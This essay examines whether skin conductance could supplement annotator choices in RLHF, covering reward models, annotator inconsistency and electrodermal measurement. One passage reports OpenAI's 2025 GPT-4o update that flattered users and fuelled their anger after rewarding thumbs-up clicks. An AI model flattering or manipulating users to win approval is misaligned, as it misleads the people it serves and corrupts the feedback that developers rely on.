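# Skin conductance as evidence of human preference in AI feedback

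## Why look to skin conductance for evidence of what people prefer?

Skin conductance is how easily a weak electric current passes through the skin, and it rises when the sweat glands of the palm become active. Psychologists measure it in microsiemens and divide the recording into a skin conductance level, which drifts over minutes, and skin conductance responses, which are rises lasting a few seconds. Palm sweating is involuntary, which is a large part of why the measure appeals to researchers who distrust what people say about themselves.

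Companies train chatbots partly by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Several recent studies have found that people's choices are less steady, and their explanations of those choices less reliable, than this training method assumes. A bodily signal such as skin conductance might provide evidence that people's answers alone do not. Which evidence would be useful depends on how the companies use people's choices.

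### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such choices into a training signal. Coyne (2026) describes four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators (people a developer pays or asks to judge AI answers) rank different answers. If more than one annotator judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer, and finally adjusts the AI system to produce higher-scoring answers. In that last step, the reward model scores the answers using whatever it learned, good or bad, from the annotators' preference labels.

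RLHF is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside training on examples of good answers and training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF is now used mostly for style and for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. Comparing answers suits this purpose because people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. But a comparison shows only which answer the annotator preferred, and both may be wrong. Annotators often also mark how strong their preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred.

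Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Give answer A the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B), and let d be the difference s(A) − s(B). The probability that an annotator prefers A is then the logistic function of d:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose A scores 4 and B scores 1. Then d is 3 and the probability is about 0.95, so roughly 95 annotators in 100 should pick A. Scores of 104 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Training takes the labels as given and adjusts the scores to make those labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Here the penalty is 0.05 for a label favoring A and 3.05 for a label favoring B, so a single surprising label strongly affects the scores.

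The formula allows for annotators who make mistakes or hesitate, but it assumes that each answer has a fixed strength and that the annotators' choices, however noisy, reflect that strength.

### Doubts about the labels

The simplest way to check a stated preference is to ask for it again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbots to use stored personal information. Ten participants returned after three days and compared the same pairs of answers again, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it only slightly better. These samples are small, and the 29 slight preferences leave a margin of error of about 18 points either way, but the researchers gave the results enough weight to drop slight preferences when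 they tested their models.

Average preferences can be stable even when individual judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising inside chatbot answers, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who needs only the average preference, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. If a page's layout nudges everyone towards the longer answer, it will skew both halves in the same direction and the estimates will still agree.

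In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well annotators know their own choices. The method comes from psychology experiments in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly switched them. People noticed only 13% of the switches when they happened. Wu recruited 50 annotators online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers. On half the trials, the annotator then saw the selected answer alone on a new page and had to explain the choice. On four of those trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the annotator's selection. Annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators caught none. One annotator chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised as "specific and accurate" a swapped answer that described Lucifer as a planet.

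The 91% rate of missed substitutions does not show that the annotators had no preference in the first place. They had just read two unfamiliar texts, and the new page gave them nothing to compare the substitute with. Wu also did not ask anyone to choose again. The written explanations suggest that something of the first judgement survived. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the explanation fitted the answer the annotator had really chosen, although the other answer was on the screen. Only 42 explanations took up the content of the swapped answer, and another 71 were too vague to place. The results count most against the idea that a developer can check a label by asking the annotator to defend it.

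In a separate test without annotators, Wu measured how much mislabelling a reward model can tolerate. Wu flipped a random share of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, then trained two reward models on it. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in the smaller model, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. Accuracy, or how often the model scores the chosen answer higher, changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were flipped and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

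The Bradley–Terry formula explains this odd pattern. In the pair above, 95% of annotators would choose A, which corresponds to a gap of 3. If 16% of the labels are flipped at random, A's share drops to 81% and the gap shrinks to 1.4. A still comes out ahead, so accuracy doesn't reveal the change, even though the gap that steers later training is only about half as large.

Wu also found that flipping labels on close pairs did far more harm than flipping the same number on clear ones. This is a problem because people seem to waver most on close pairs. But both of Wu's reward models were small by commercial standards, and larger ones may tolerate more flipped labels. The 91% figure also doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong in practice, since nobody swaps the choices of working annotators.

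In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether annotators always have a preference to report. Their evidence is ratings on a 100-point scale, not choices between two answers. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange (a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's offer of help) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. One gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

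Ghafouri and colleagues scored the PluriHarms annotators for inconsistency by comparing the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of a random sample of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts.

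The headline figure of 18.6% may overstate what filtering does. In the simulated panels of five annotators described in the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changed verdict when only consistent annotators voted, and 11 changed when only inconsistent annotators did. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, comes near 18.6%, so 11% looks like the safer estimate. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because Li and colleagues deliberately built a set of prompts ranging from benign to dangerous, and a discerning annotator's ratings should vary across it. Even at 11%, though, the choice of whom to count as reliable changes a fair number of safety judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences where one answer is plainly better, but they worry about contested questions.

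Developers can have an AI judge make the comparisons, and many do use AI feedback, but it has not so far removed the need for human evidence. On the clear-cut pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with no special training matched the participants' choices 60% of the time. When Wu told AI judges that the answer they had not chosen was much better and that they should reconsider, the median judge changed its choice in 91% of cases.

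### Three things called preference

Part of the trouble is that "preference" is ambiguous. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates several meanings, three of which matter for AI feedback. A preference can be a choice (the annotator clicks on A), a considered evaluation (the annotator judges that A is better, in some respect or all things considered), or a momentary liking (the annotator enjoys A more). Someone who asks for comments on a business plan and gets one flattering answer and one blunt, correct one may enjoy the flattery, judge the blunt answer better, and click on either, depending on the instructions and the time of day.

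Economists have argued over these meanings for more than a century, a history covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Earlier economists treated pleasure as the quantity behind every decision. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not accept his proposal, but RLHF is fairly close to it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF's reliance on preferences to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose.

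Using a sensor on the palm seems to revive the project that Pareto gave up, which was to measure pleasure directly without relying on choices. It is doubtful that skin conductance measures pleasure at all. Hausman (2012) also concludes that comparisons of enjoyment do not determine choices, because people weigh other things as well. Even a perfect measure of pleasure would therefore leave out the considered evaluation, which is usually what a developer wants from an annotator.

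OpenAI ran into something like this gap in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The company suspects that this signal and other changes combined to cause the problem, and it concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A signal tied more closely to momentary pleasure could favour them even more.

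### Three jobs for a bodily signal

Wu mentions only in passing that some people who do not report a swap may still notice it at some level, as work on pupil size suggests. Wu sets the point aside because annotation platforms collect labels, not physiological signals. That is true of current platforms, but one that recorded skin conductance could use it in at least three ways, each with very different requirements for the signal.

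The most ambitious use of skin conductance is to replace the label. The annotator would read both answers, and the developer would infer the preference from the signal without asking for a choice. For that to work, the signal has to differ between A and B in a dependable direction, for reasons connected with the quality of the answers. It also has to suit the annotator's role, and Coyne distinguishes between the roles annotators can play. Some developers use annotators to extend their own judgement to cases they have no time for. An annotator's private reaction is then irrelevant, because the label is meant to record what the developer would have said. In other projects, annotators have some authority of their own as representatives of the public, and their labels work rather like votes. Skin conductance is a poor substitute for a vote, because the annotator has not decided anything. It best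 suits projects that treat annotators as a source of evidence, for example about whether a text disturbs people.

A more modest plan keeps the annotator's choice as the label and uses skin conductance to check it. The signal would only need to differ between firm and shaky choices, not show which answer the person preferred, so that a developer could give the shaky ones less weight or ask again. Mouse tracking offers a precedent. It is another form of implicit feedback, meaning evidence of a person's judgement that comes from behaviour or bodily signals rather than from a question. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers, so that 300 annotators had to uncover the words with the mouse as they read. Annotators who re-read an answer tended to agree more with the others who judged the same pair, while long reading times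 were associated with less agreement. Agreement among three people is an imperfect measure of whether a label is sound. Mouse tracking needs no special equipment and works over the internet, so skin conductance would have to add information that mouse tracking doesn't provide.

The signal could also be used just to track whether an annotator is tired, bored, tense or upset by the material. Lambert points out that a person's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while training treats each label as independent of the last. A developer who could see such a shift might schedule breaks or discard labels from the end of a long session. For this purpose, the slowly changing skin conductance level may matter as much as the brief responses, and neither has to reflect a preference for A or B.

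## What does a skin conductance response measure?

For any of these jobs, the reading from an annotator's hand depends mostly on how much sweat is in the ducts under the electrodes. A skin conductance response usually results from a burst of activity in the nerves that supply the sweat glands. Several steps separate an annotator's opinion of an answer from a rise on the recording, and factors other than opinion can affect each step.

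### From the brain to the sweat glands

*The Electrodermal System*, a handbook chapter by Dawson, Schell and Filion, describes three levels at which the brain controls palm sweating. The highest level consists of the cortex, including areas that plan movement, and the basal ganglia beneath it. The middle level consists of the hypothalamus, which regulates body temperature, and the limbic system, which plays a part in emotion. The lowest level is the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. Much of the evidence comes from cats, though brain scans and studies of patients with brain injuries have since linked human responses to areas that assess how significant an event is.

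*Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* (Posada-Quintero and Chon, 2020) links the reticular formation with large movements and muscle tension, the hypothalamus with cooling the body, the amygdala (part of the limbic system) with emotion, the premotor cortex with fine movements, and the prefrontal cortex with attention. All of these regions act on the same sweat glands, so a recording from the palm doesn't show which one was active. An annotator who clicks on an answer might produce a skin conductance response because the answer was alarming, or just because clicking is a fine movement.

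The signal travels from the brain down the spinal cord and out through the sympathetic nervous system, the involuntary system that readies the body for exertion. It then reaches the sweat glands through the sudomotor nerves, which make them secrete. These nerves fire in short bursts. Bach, Friston and Dolan (2010), in *Analytic measures for quantification of arousal from spontaneous skin conductance fluctuations*, put the length of a spontaneous burst at half a second to a second and cite evidence that the number of glands activated rises in proportion to the burst's strength.

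Most sympathetic nerves release noradrenaline at their targets, but the sudomotor nerves release acetylcholine. Acetylcholine is the usual transmitter of the parasympathetic system, which generally opposes the sympathetic one, and physiologists once suspected that both systems controlled sweating. Horn (2018) recounts in *The sacral autonomic outflow is parasympathetic* that developing sudomotor nerve cells first make noradrenaline, like their neighbours. When they reach the sweat glands, substances released by the glands make them switch to acetylcholine.

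Transplants in rats support this account. *The diversity of neuronal phenotypes in rodent and human autonomic ganglia* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers moved skin from the footpad, where rats have sweat glands, to places that noradrenaline-releasing nerves normally supply. The nerves there switched to acetylcholine too. Human nerves seem to have made the same switch, since *The autonomic innervation of hairy skin in humans* (2019) reports that acetylcholine-releasing fibres around sweat glands often still contain an enzyme used to make noradrenaline. The nerves are still sympathetic after the switch, because physiologists classify them mainly by where they leave the spinal cord and what they supply.

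Skin conductance is a more specific measure of sympathetic activity than heart rate or pupil size. Heart rate and pupil size can increase because sympathetic activity rises, parasympathetic activity falls, or both. Palm sweat glands have only a sympathetic nerve supply, so any nerve signal that raises skin conductance is sympathetic.

### Why the palm?

Eccrine sweat glands cover nearly the whole body, and most of them exist to cool it. Those on the palms and soles seem to serve mainly to improve grip. Slightly damp skin slips less and feels textures better. *Regional variations in transepidermal water loss, eccrine sweat gland density* (Taylor and Machado-Moreira, 2013) reports that the palms and soles make up 5.2% of the body's surface but hold about 25% of its sweat glands, which is roughly six times the density found elsewhere.

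The palm's sweat glands also react less to warmth. *Rapid, Large, and Synchronous Sweat and Cardiovascular Responses Upon Minor Stimuli* (2020) notes that heat doesn't usually activate the glands of the palm and sole, whereas deep breaths, mental stress and touch do. On the back or forearm, sweating to cool the body can easily hide a small reaction to an event. The palm produces much less of this background sweat in a room at a comfortable temperature.

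Other parts of the body can also show psychological sweating, but they may not be good substitutes for the hand. In *Preservation of Cognitive Performance with Age during Exertional Heat Stress* (2015), men took a stressful mental test half an hour after their last bout of exercise in the heat, and sweating increased on their forearms and upper backs in one of the experiment's conditions. *Comparison of Electrodermal Activity from Multiple Body Locations* (2022) found the closest agreement between the finger and the foot. Brief responses from the forehead and neck correlated rather poorly with those from the finger.

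### From sweat to microsiemens

The outermost layer of skin consists of dead cells and conducts electricity badly. When a sweat gland secretes, sweat rises through a duct in this dry layer. Because sweat is salty water, it conducts well, and the higher it rises, the more easily current passes through the skin. Conductance can therefore increase without the skin becoming visibly wet. In 1927 the physiologist Chester Darrow measured sweat and conductance at the same time and found that conductance began to rise about a second before moisture reached the surface.

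To record the change, a researcher tapes two electrodes to the palm or to two fingers and applies a small constant voltage between them. The device measures the current, and conductance is the current divided by the voltage:

G = I / V

If the voltage is 0.5 volts and the current is 2.5 microamperes, the conductance is 2.5 / 0.5, or 5 microsiemens. The resistance is the inverse, 0.5 volts divided by 2.5 microamperes, or 200 kilohms. Dividing 1,000 by the resistance in kilohms gives the conductance in microsiemens.

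Older studies often reported resistance instead of conductance, and the choice of unit affects how large a response appears. If a response raises conductance from 5 to 5.5 microsiemens, resistance falls from 200 to about 182 kilohms, a drop of 18. In someone who starts at 10 microsiemens, the same rise of 0.5 lowers resistance from 100 to about 95 kilohms, a drop of only 5. The first person's response therefore appears almost four times as large when measured in kilohms.

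Conductance is the better measure because the sweat ducts run side by side between the skin's surface and the tissue below. Dawson and colleagues compare them to variable resistors wired in parallel, whose conductances add up. If ten more ducts fill, they add the same number of microsiemens whether a hundred or a thousand others were already full. This is a simplified picture of the skin, but it explains why a rise of 0.5 microsiemens can mean roughly the same thing at different starting levels.

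Laboratories generally use electrodes made of silver coated with silver chloride, which limits the build-up of charge where metal meets skin, and a paste about as salty as sweat. The gels sold for heart recordings are far saltier and inflate the readings. The fingertips give larger responses than the middle segments of the fingers because they have more active glands, so values from the two sites aren't interchangeable. Many laboratories place the electrodes on the non-dominant hand, which would leave an annotator's dominant hand free for the mouse.

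### The shape of a response

The Society for Psychophysiological Research (SPR) published a committee report on these measurements in 2012, and SPR's *Guidelines Papers* page still lists it as the society's electrodermal guideline. The report covers recording with direct current, which is the usual method, with alternating current, and with no external current. It also recommends which details of methods and results researchers should publish. Dawson and Filion sat on the committee, so the report and the handbook chapter are not independent of each other. The typical values below come from the chapter, and those for the level, the response and the spontaneous rate describe healthy young adults.

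| Measure | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | The slowly changing background | 2–20 microsiemens |
| Latency | Time from the event to the start of the rise | 1–3 seconds |
| Rise time | Time from the start of the rise to the peak | 1–3 seconds |
| Amplitude | Height of the peak above the start of the rise | 0.1–1.0 microsiemens |
| Half-recovery time | Time from the peak until half the rise has gone | 2–10 seconds |
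| Minimum amplitude | Smallest rise that researchers count as a response | 0.01–0.05 microsiemens |
| Spontaneous rate | Responses without an identifiable trigger, at rest | 1–3 per minute |

When a person with a skin conductance level of 5 microsiemens hears an unexpected tone, their conductance does not change for about two seconds. It then rises to perhaps 5.5 microsiemens, peaking around four seconds after the tone, and falls back to 5.25 between six and fourteen seconds after the tone. If the tone keeps repeating, the responses shrink and typically stop after two to eight presentations.

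Other sources give wider ranges. Posada-Quintero and Chon allow up to five seconds for the latency and up to five more for the rise. Braithwaite, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *A Guide for Analysing Electrodermal Activity (EDA) & Skin Conductance Responses (SCRs)*, put the usual maximum amplitude at 2 to 3 microsiemens, with rare responses of about 8 when the experiment is frightening. They trace the popular minimum of 0.05 microsiemens to paper charts, on which it was roughly the smallest visible shift. Digital equipment detects smaller rises, so many researchers have lowered the threshold. Two laboratories that use different thresholds can therefore count different numbers of responses in the same recording.

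The delay makes skin conductance awkward to use in studies of reading. Someone reading about four words a second is some 16 words past an irritating phrase by the time the response to it peaks. If the next sentence is irritating too, the reader's response to it begins before the first response has faded.

It is less certain how closely the size of a response follows the strength of the nerve burst behind it. In *Testing a linear time invariant model for skin conductance responses*, Gerster, Namer and colleagues (2017) inserted fine electrodes into a nerve near the ankle in seven volunteers and recorded the nerve and the skin of the foot together while the volunteers listened to bursts of loud noise. They later excluded one volunteer because of a noisy signal. They then tried to predict the skin's response from the nerve's activity, using a single response shape for everyone. This accounted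 for 68% of the variation in skin conductance when they let the conversion factor between nerve and skin differ from one noise to the next, but only 39% when they used one fixed factor per person.

The second test bypassed the brain. Gerster and colleagues reanalysed recordings from four women in whom experimenters had numbed the nerves of the arm at the armpit, then electrically stimulated one of those nerves near the wrist. When the pulses came less often than about once every 1.7 seconds, the model explained about 95% of the variation if its conversion factor could again change from pulse to pulse, but 20% or less if the factor was fixed. When the pulses came faster, the skin responded strongly for a few seconds and then much more weakly.

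So the shape of a response is quite predictable, but its height is a loose guide to the strength of the nerve signal. Some of that looseness may come from the experiments. The samples were tiny, and an electrode can shift slightly and reach different fibres each time, including fibres that supply skin outside the recorded patch. Bach (2014), in *Sympathetic nerve activity can be estimated from skin conductance responses*, disputed a claim by Henderson and colleagues that nobody can recover the nerve activity from the skin at all. Bach, who is also one of Gerster's co-authors, seems to be right, at least when bursts are well spaced. But these results don't allow a developer to treat a single response of 0.6 microsiemens as twice the reaction of one of 0.3.

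### Responses without a trigger

An event-related response follows an identifiable event closely enough for researchers to attribute it to that event. In practice, they attribute to the event any response that begins within a set window, commonly one to three or one to four seconds after it. A response that begins without an identifiable event is called nonspecific, or spontaneous. The two kinds look alike on the recording, so researchers can tell them apart only by their timing.

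Timing alone will sometimes mislead. Suppose a resting person produces two spontaneous responses a minute, at random moments, and the window is three seconds long. The expected number of spontaneous responses per window is 2 × 3/60, or 0.1. If the responses occur independently of one another, the probability that at least one starts inside the window is:

P = 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

Nearly one event in ten would appear to cause a response even if no event had any effect. A researcher who showed someone 40 answers, two for each of 20 comparisons, should expect about four false responses.

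The problem grows quickly with arousal. Braithwaite and colleagues cite rates of 20 to 25 spontaneous responses a minute in highly aroused people. At 20 a minute, the same three-second window contains at least one spontaneous response 63% of the time. This figure assumes that responses occur independently, which is crude at this rate because responses so close together overlap and become hard to count. Even so, the signal is clearly most ambiguous when people are most aroused.

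A narrower window catches fewer false responses but misses real ones that start late. It also works only if the researcher knows when the event happened. This is harder to know with a written answer than with a tone, because the part that pleases or annoys the reader could be anywhere in the answer. If the window has to cover 30 seconds of reading, a person who has two spontaneous responses a minute will have at least one during the window 63% of the time, the same figure as for the highly aroused person above.

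Spontaneous responses should occur about equally often during the better and the worse answer, so over many comparisons they add noise without favouring either. This is little help to a developer who wants to know what one annotator thought of one pair. If one answer takes longer to read, more spontaneous responses will also occur while the annotator reads it, so raw counts would rise with the answer's length regardless of what the annotator thought of it.

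### Causes that are not psychological

A response is called "spontaneous" only because the researcher found no trigger for it. A deep breath or a shift in a chair is enough to produce a response. Dawson and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell which responses are truly spontaneous unless they also record breathing and movement. Sighs are especially confusing, because an annotator might sigh at a bad answer or for no reason connected with the task. Speech involves both breathing and movement, so asking annotators to explain their choices aloud would contaminate the recording at the moments of most interest.

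Pressing on an electrode or pulling its cable changes the contact between metal, paste and skin, which makes the recorded conductance jump even though no nerve has activated the sweat glands. These jumps are often too abrupt to be mistaken for a real response, but more gradual changes are harder to spot. Keeping the hand with the electrodes still on a desk prevents many of them.

The surroundings mostly affect the slow background level. In the normal range of room temperatures, the level tends to rise as the room gets warmer and the outer skin takes up moisture. Dawson and colleagues cite a recommendation to keep the room at 23°C, and advise keeping humidity as constant as possible and controlling for the time of day. Soap and water lower conductance for a while, so some laboratories have everyone wash their hands before the electrodes go on. People who label answers at home work in different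 rooms at all hours, so differences between their levels would partly reflect how warm their rooms are.

Skin conductance also depends on physical traits unrelated to what a person thinks or feels. People with a thicker outer layer of skin tend to have lower conductance, so a level of 8 microsiemens can be high for one person and low for another.

Medication is easy to overlook as a cause of weak responses. The sudomotor nerves release acetylcholine, so a drug that blocks acetylcholine can shrink or abolish the responses regardless of what is happening in the brain. Some older antihistamines, some older antidepressants and drugs for an overactive bladder have this effect. An annotator taking one of these antihistamines for hay fever could read a deeply upsetting answer and show almost no skin conductance response.

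## How does baseline subtraction isolate the response, and when does it fail?

Skin conductance responses are small compared with the level beneath them, so a raw reading after an event mostly reflects the level. Baseline subtraction is the simplest way to remove it. The researcher averages the conductance over a short window before the event, finds the highest value in a window after the event, and takes the difference:

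score = highest conductance after the event − average conductance before it

If a tone raises one person's conductance from 5.00 to 5.50 microsiemens and another's from 12.00 to 12.50, both score 0.50. The method doesn't require anyone to judge where a response begins, and a short script can score thousands of events. In *EzySCR*, Ney, Pardo and Lipp (2024) criticize the method and offer a rival program, but describe it as still among the most popular in research on fear learning.

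The calculation assumes that conductance would have stayed at its earlier average if the event had never happened. If conductance was already moving, the score mixes the response with that movement. Let D be the amount by which the background would have changed anyway between the baseline and the peak:

score = response + D

D can be positive or negative, and a researcher can't work it out from the score alone.

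Trough-to-peak scoring requires a weaker assumption than baseline subtraction. The researcher subtracts the low point where the rise began from the peak, so the background only has to stay constant during the rise, which usually lasts one to three seconds. If conductance falls throughout the window, the score is zero because there is no rise, whereas baseline subtraction can give a negative number.

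### Choices that change the score

Two laboratories that both report baseline subtraction may have done quite different things. Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2024), in *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, showed people erotic, pleasant or neutral films to test how the films affected their sense of time. Candini, Battaglia and colleagues (2021), in *The physiological correlates of interpersonal space*, had a stranger stand at various distances from the participant, as close as 25 centimetres. Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026), in *SRL Proxemics*, had people wear robotic arms that a hidden operator moved near their bodies. Le, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reward sensitivity and electrodermal responses to actions and outcomes*, paid people to press a button at a green signal and hold back at a red one.

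| Study | Baseline | Window for the peak | Further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render and colleagues | 0.5 seconds | The whole trial | Dropped trials that went out of range |
| Candini and colleagues | 1 second | 0.5–4.5 seconds after the event | Set responses below 0.02 microsiemens to zero, then took square roots |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 seconds | 1–5 seconds after the event | Took logarithms, then standardised |
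| Le and colleagues | 7 seconds, from the previous trial | 0–7 seconds after the event | Repeated the analysis with cube roots |

A long baseline averages out small fluctuations, but its midpoint is earlier, so a drifting level has more time to move. Benedek and Kaernbach (2010), in *A continuous measure of phasic electrodermal activity*, treat a fall of 0.02 microsiemens per second as typical when no responses are occurring. Suppose the level falls at that rate while a response adds 0.20 microsiemens and peaks four seconds after the event. A one-second baseline gives a score of 0.11, a five-second baseline gives 0.07, and a seven-second baseline gives 0.05, which is only a quarter of the response. Trough-to-peak scoring would give 0.15 if the rise began 1.5 seconds after the event.

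A long baseline is also more likely to include another event. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a new package arrived every three to five seconds, so a five-second baseline would often include part of the previous handover. Le and colleagues took their baseline from a trial in which the participant had just pressed the button correctly and won money, so it probably contained a reaction to the win. Every trial they scored followed a trial of that kind, so the error should be about the same for wins and losses. This doesn't obviously undermine their finding that losses produced larger responses than wins, but it makes their scores poor estimates of how large either response was.

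Researchers sometimes want the baseline to include an earlier reaction. *Eye Contact Is a Two-Way Street*, a study of pairs of people looking at each other, used the eight seconds before each trial so that the baseline would cover the investigator's instructions. The score is then the difference between conductance during the trial and its average during the instructions, which is reasonable to measure but is not the change from rest.

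The response window has to be long enough to contain the peak, which usually comes two to six seconds after the event. A window that closes at 4.5 seconds will cut off the slowest responses before they peak. A longer window catches them but leaves more time for drift and unrelated responses. *Blunted responses to reward in remitted post-traumatic stress disorder* took the highest point in an entire block of trials and subtracted a two-second baseline. A slow rise in skin conductance level could easily produce a high score on that measure without any distinct response.

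Taking the highest point is also a problem because recordings always fluctuate a little, and the maximum of a fluctuating signal is above its average even when there is no response. The maximum tends to be higher in a longer window, so if the window lasts as long as an annotator spends reading, long answers will tend to score higher than short ones for this reason alone.

Render and colleagues divided each film into thirds. They compared the peak in the first third with the film's opening half-second, and the peak in each later third with the average of the third before it. This procedure detects new increases in arousal but misses arousal that persists. Suppose a film quickly raises conductance by 1 microsiemens and keeps it there. The first third scores about 1 and the other two score about 0, so a viewer who remained highly aroused would appear to have calmed down.

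Researchers also set a minimum size for a response, such as 0.02 or 0.05 microsiemens. This excludes rises too small to trust when they use trough-to-peak scoring. With baseline subtraction, however, the measured difference includes drift, so a slow rise of 0.05 microsiemens meets the minimum even if there was no response.

How a researcher handles small and negative scores can change an average considerably. Suppose three trials score 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10. Their mean is 0.10 if the researcher keeps the negative score, 0.13 if they replace it with zero, and 0.20 if they drop it. Ney and colleagues point out that a negative score cannot be a response because a response is by definition a rise. That is a good reason not to interpret −0.10 as a reaction in reverse, but a weaker reason to enter zero, since a falling signal may hide a real response.

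Candini and colleagues subtracted the baseline and then measured the "peak-to-peak" size of the largest deflection in the window. Their description doesn't make clear whether they measured the peak from a trough or from zero, so anyone repeating the analysis would have to guess. If they measured from a trough, subtracting the baseline had no effect, because it lowers both points equally. If they measured from zero, the score is an ordinary baseline-subtracted peak and is sensitive to drift.

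Most researchers also transform the scores, because a few very large responses can dominate an average. Those who use a logarithm usually take ln(1 + x), because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This hardly changes small responses (0.10 becomes 0.095) but shrinks a response of 2.00 to 1.10. The square root changes small responses much more. It turns 0.02 into 0.14, which widens the gap between responses just above Candini and colleagues' cut-off and those just below it, which are scored as zero. Negative scores have no real square root, so researchers must decide how to treat them before using this transform.

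A transformation can reverse a comparison. Suppose an annotator's skin conductance responses are 0 and 0.64 for two answers from chatbot A, then 0.25 for each of two answers from chatbot B.

| Scores | Mean for A | Mean for B | Larger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.32 | 0.25 | A |
| ln(1 + x) | 0.25 | 0.22 | A |
| Square root | 0.40 | 0.50 | B |

None of the three is simply correct. The untransformed mean gives full weight to the one strong reaction, and the square root favours moderate but regular reactions. A researcher who picks the transformation after seeing the results could therefore choose the winner. The choice often makes no difference. When Le and colleagues repeated their analysis with cube roots, the findings were almost identical.

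### When one response overlaps another

Drift of 0.02 microsiemens per second is slow compared with the fall that follows a response. Suppose the underlying level is steady at 5.00 microsiemens, but an earlier response has not yet faded. At the moment of a new event it still contributes 0.40 microsiemens, and it decays with a time constant of four seconds, meaning that it shrinks to about 37% of its size every four seconds. After t seconds, the remaining tail is:

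tail = 0.40 × exp(−t/4)

The event causes a new response that begins at 1.5 seconds and rises steadily to a peak of 0.20 at four seconds. Conductance is the sum of the three parts.

| Time from the event | Level | Tail | New response | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the second before | 5.000 | 0.454 | 0 | 5.454 |
| 1.5 seconds | 5.000 | 0.275 | 0 | 5.275 |
| 4 seconds | 5.000 | 0.147 | 0.200 | 5.347 |

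The true response is 0.20, but baseline subtraction with a one-second baseline gives 5.347 − 5.454, or about −0.11, and trough-to-peak scoring gives 5.347 − 5.275, or about 0.07.

Both errors come from the tail, which falls by 0.307 between the baseline and the peak. That is more than the new response adds, so the baseline-subtracted score is negative. The tail falls by only 0.128 between 1.5 and four seconds, so trough-to-peak scoring misses less of the response, though still almost two-thirds of it.

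These figures assume that the search for the peak starts one second after the event. If it starts at half a second, as in Candini and colleagues, a script would select the first point in the window instead of the peak of the response, because conductance is 5.353 at half a second and 5.347 at four seconds. The score would be −0.10, the same as if the event had caused no response.

A longer pause before the event removes most of this error. In this example, the event would have to come about 11 seconds later for the baseline error to fall below 0.02, a tenth of the response. In *Time-series analysis for rapid event-related skin conductance responses*, Bach, Flandin and colleagues (2009) left around 30 seconds or more between loud noises and disturbing pictures when they wanted to see complete responses. They note that many experiments in cognitive neuroscience present events too close together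 for an accurate baseline.

Benedek and Kaernbach measured how much trough-to-peak scoring misses. They played 48 students pairs of loud noise bursts, with the bursts two, four, six or eight seconds apart and 40 seconds between pairs. They scored the response to the second burst in two ways, from trough to peak and after using a mathematical model to remove the tail of the first response. On a logarithmic scale, the trough-to-peak scores were 82% lower than the model's scores at two seconds, 42% lower at four, and 35% lower at six and eight.

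Trough-to-peak scoring found no response at all to the second burst in 64% of trials when the bursts were two seconds apart and 33% at four seconds, but in only 5% at six and 7% at eight. With Benedek and Kaernbach's model, the figure stayed below 7% at every interval. These percentages may exaggerate the loss because they treat that model as the standard. Even so, trough-to-peak scoring probably missed real responses at short intervals, unless the second burst had less effect on the students when it came sooner.

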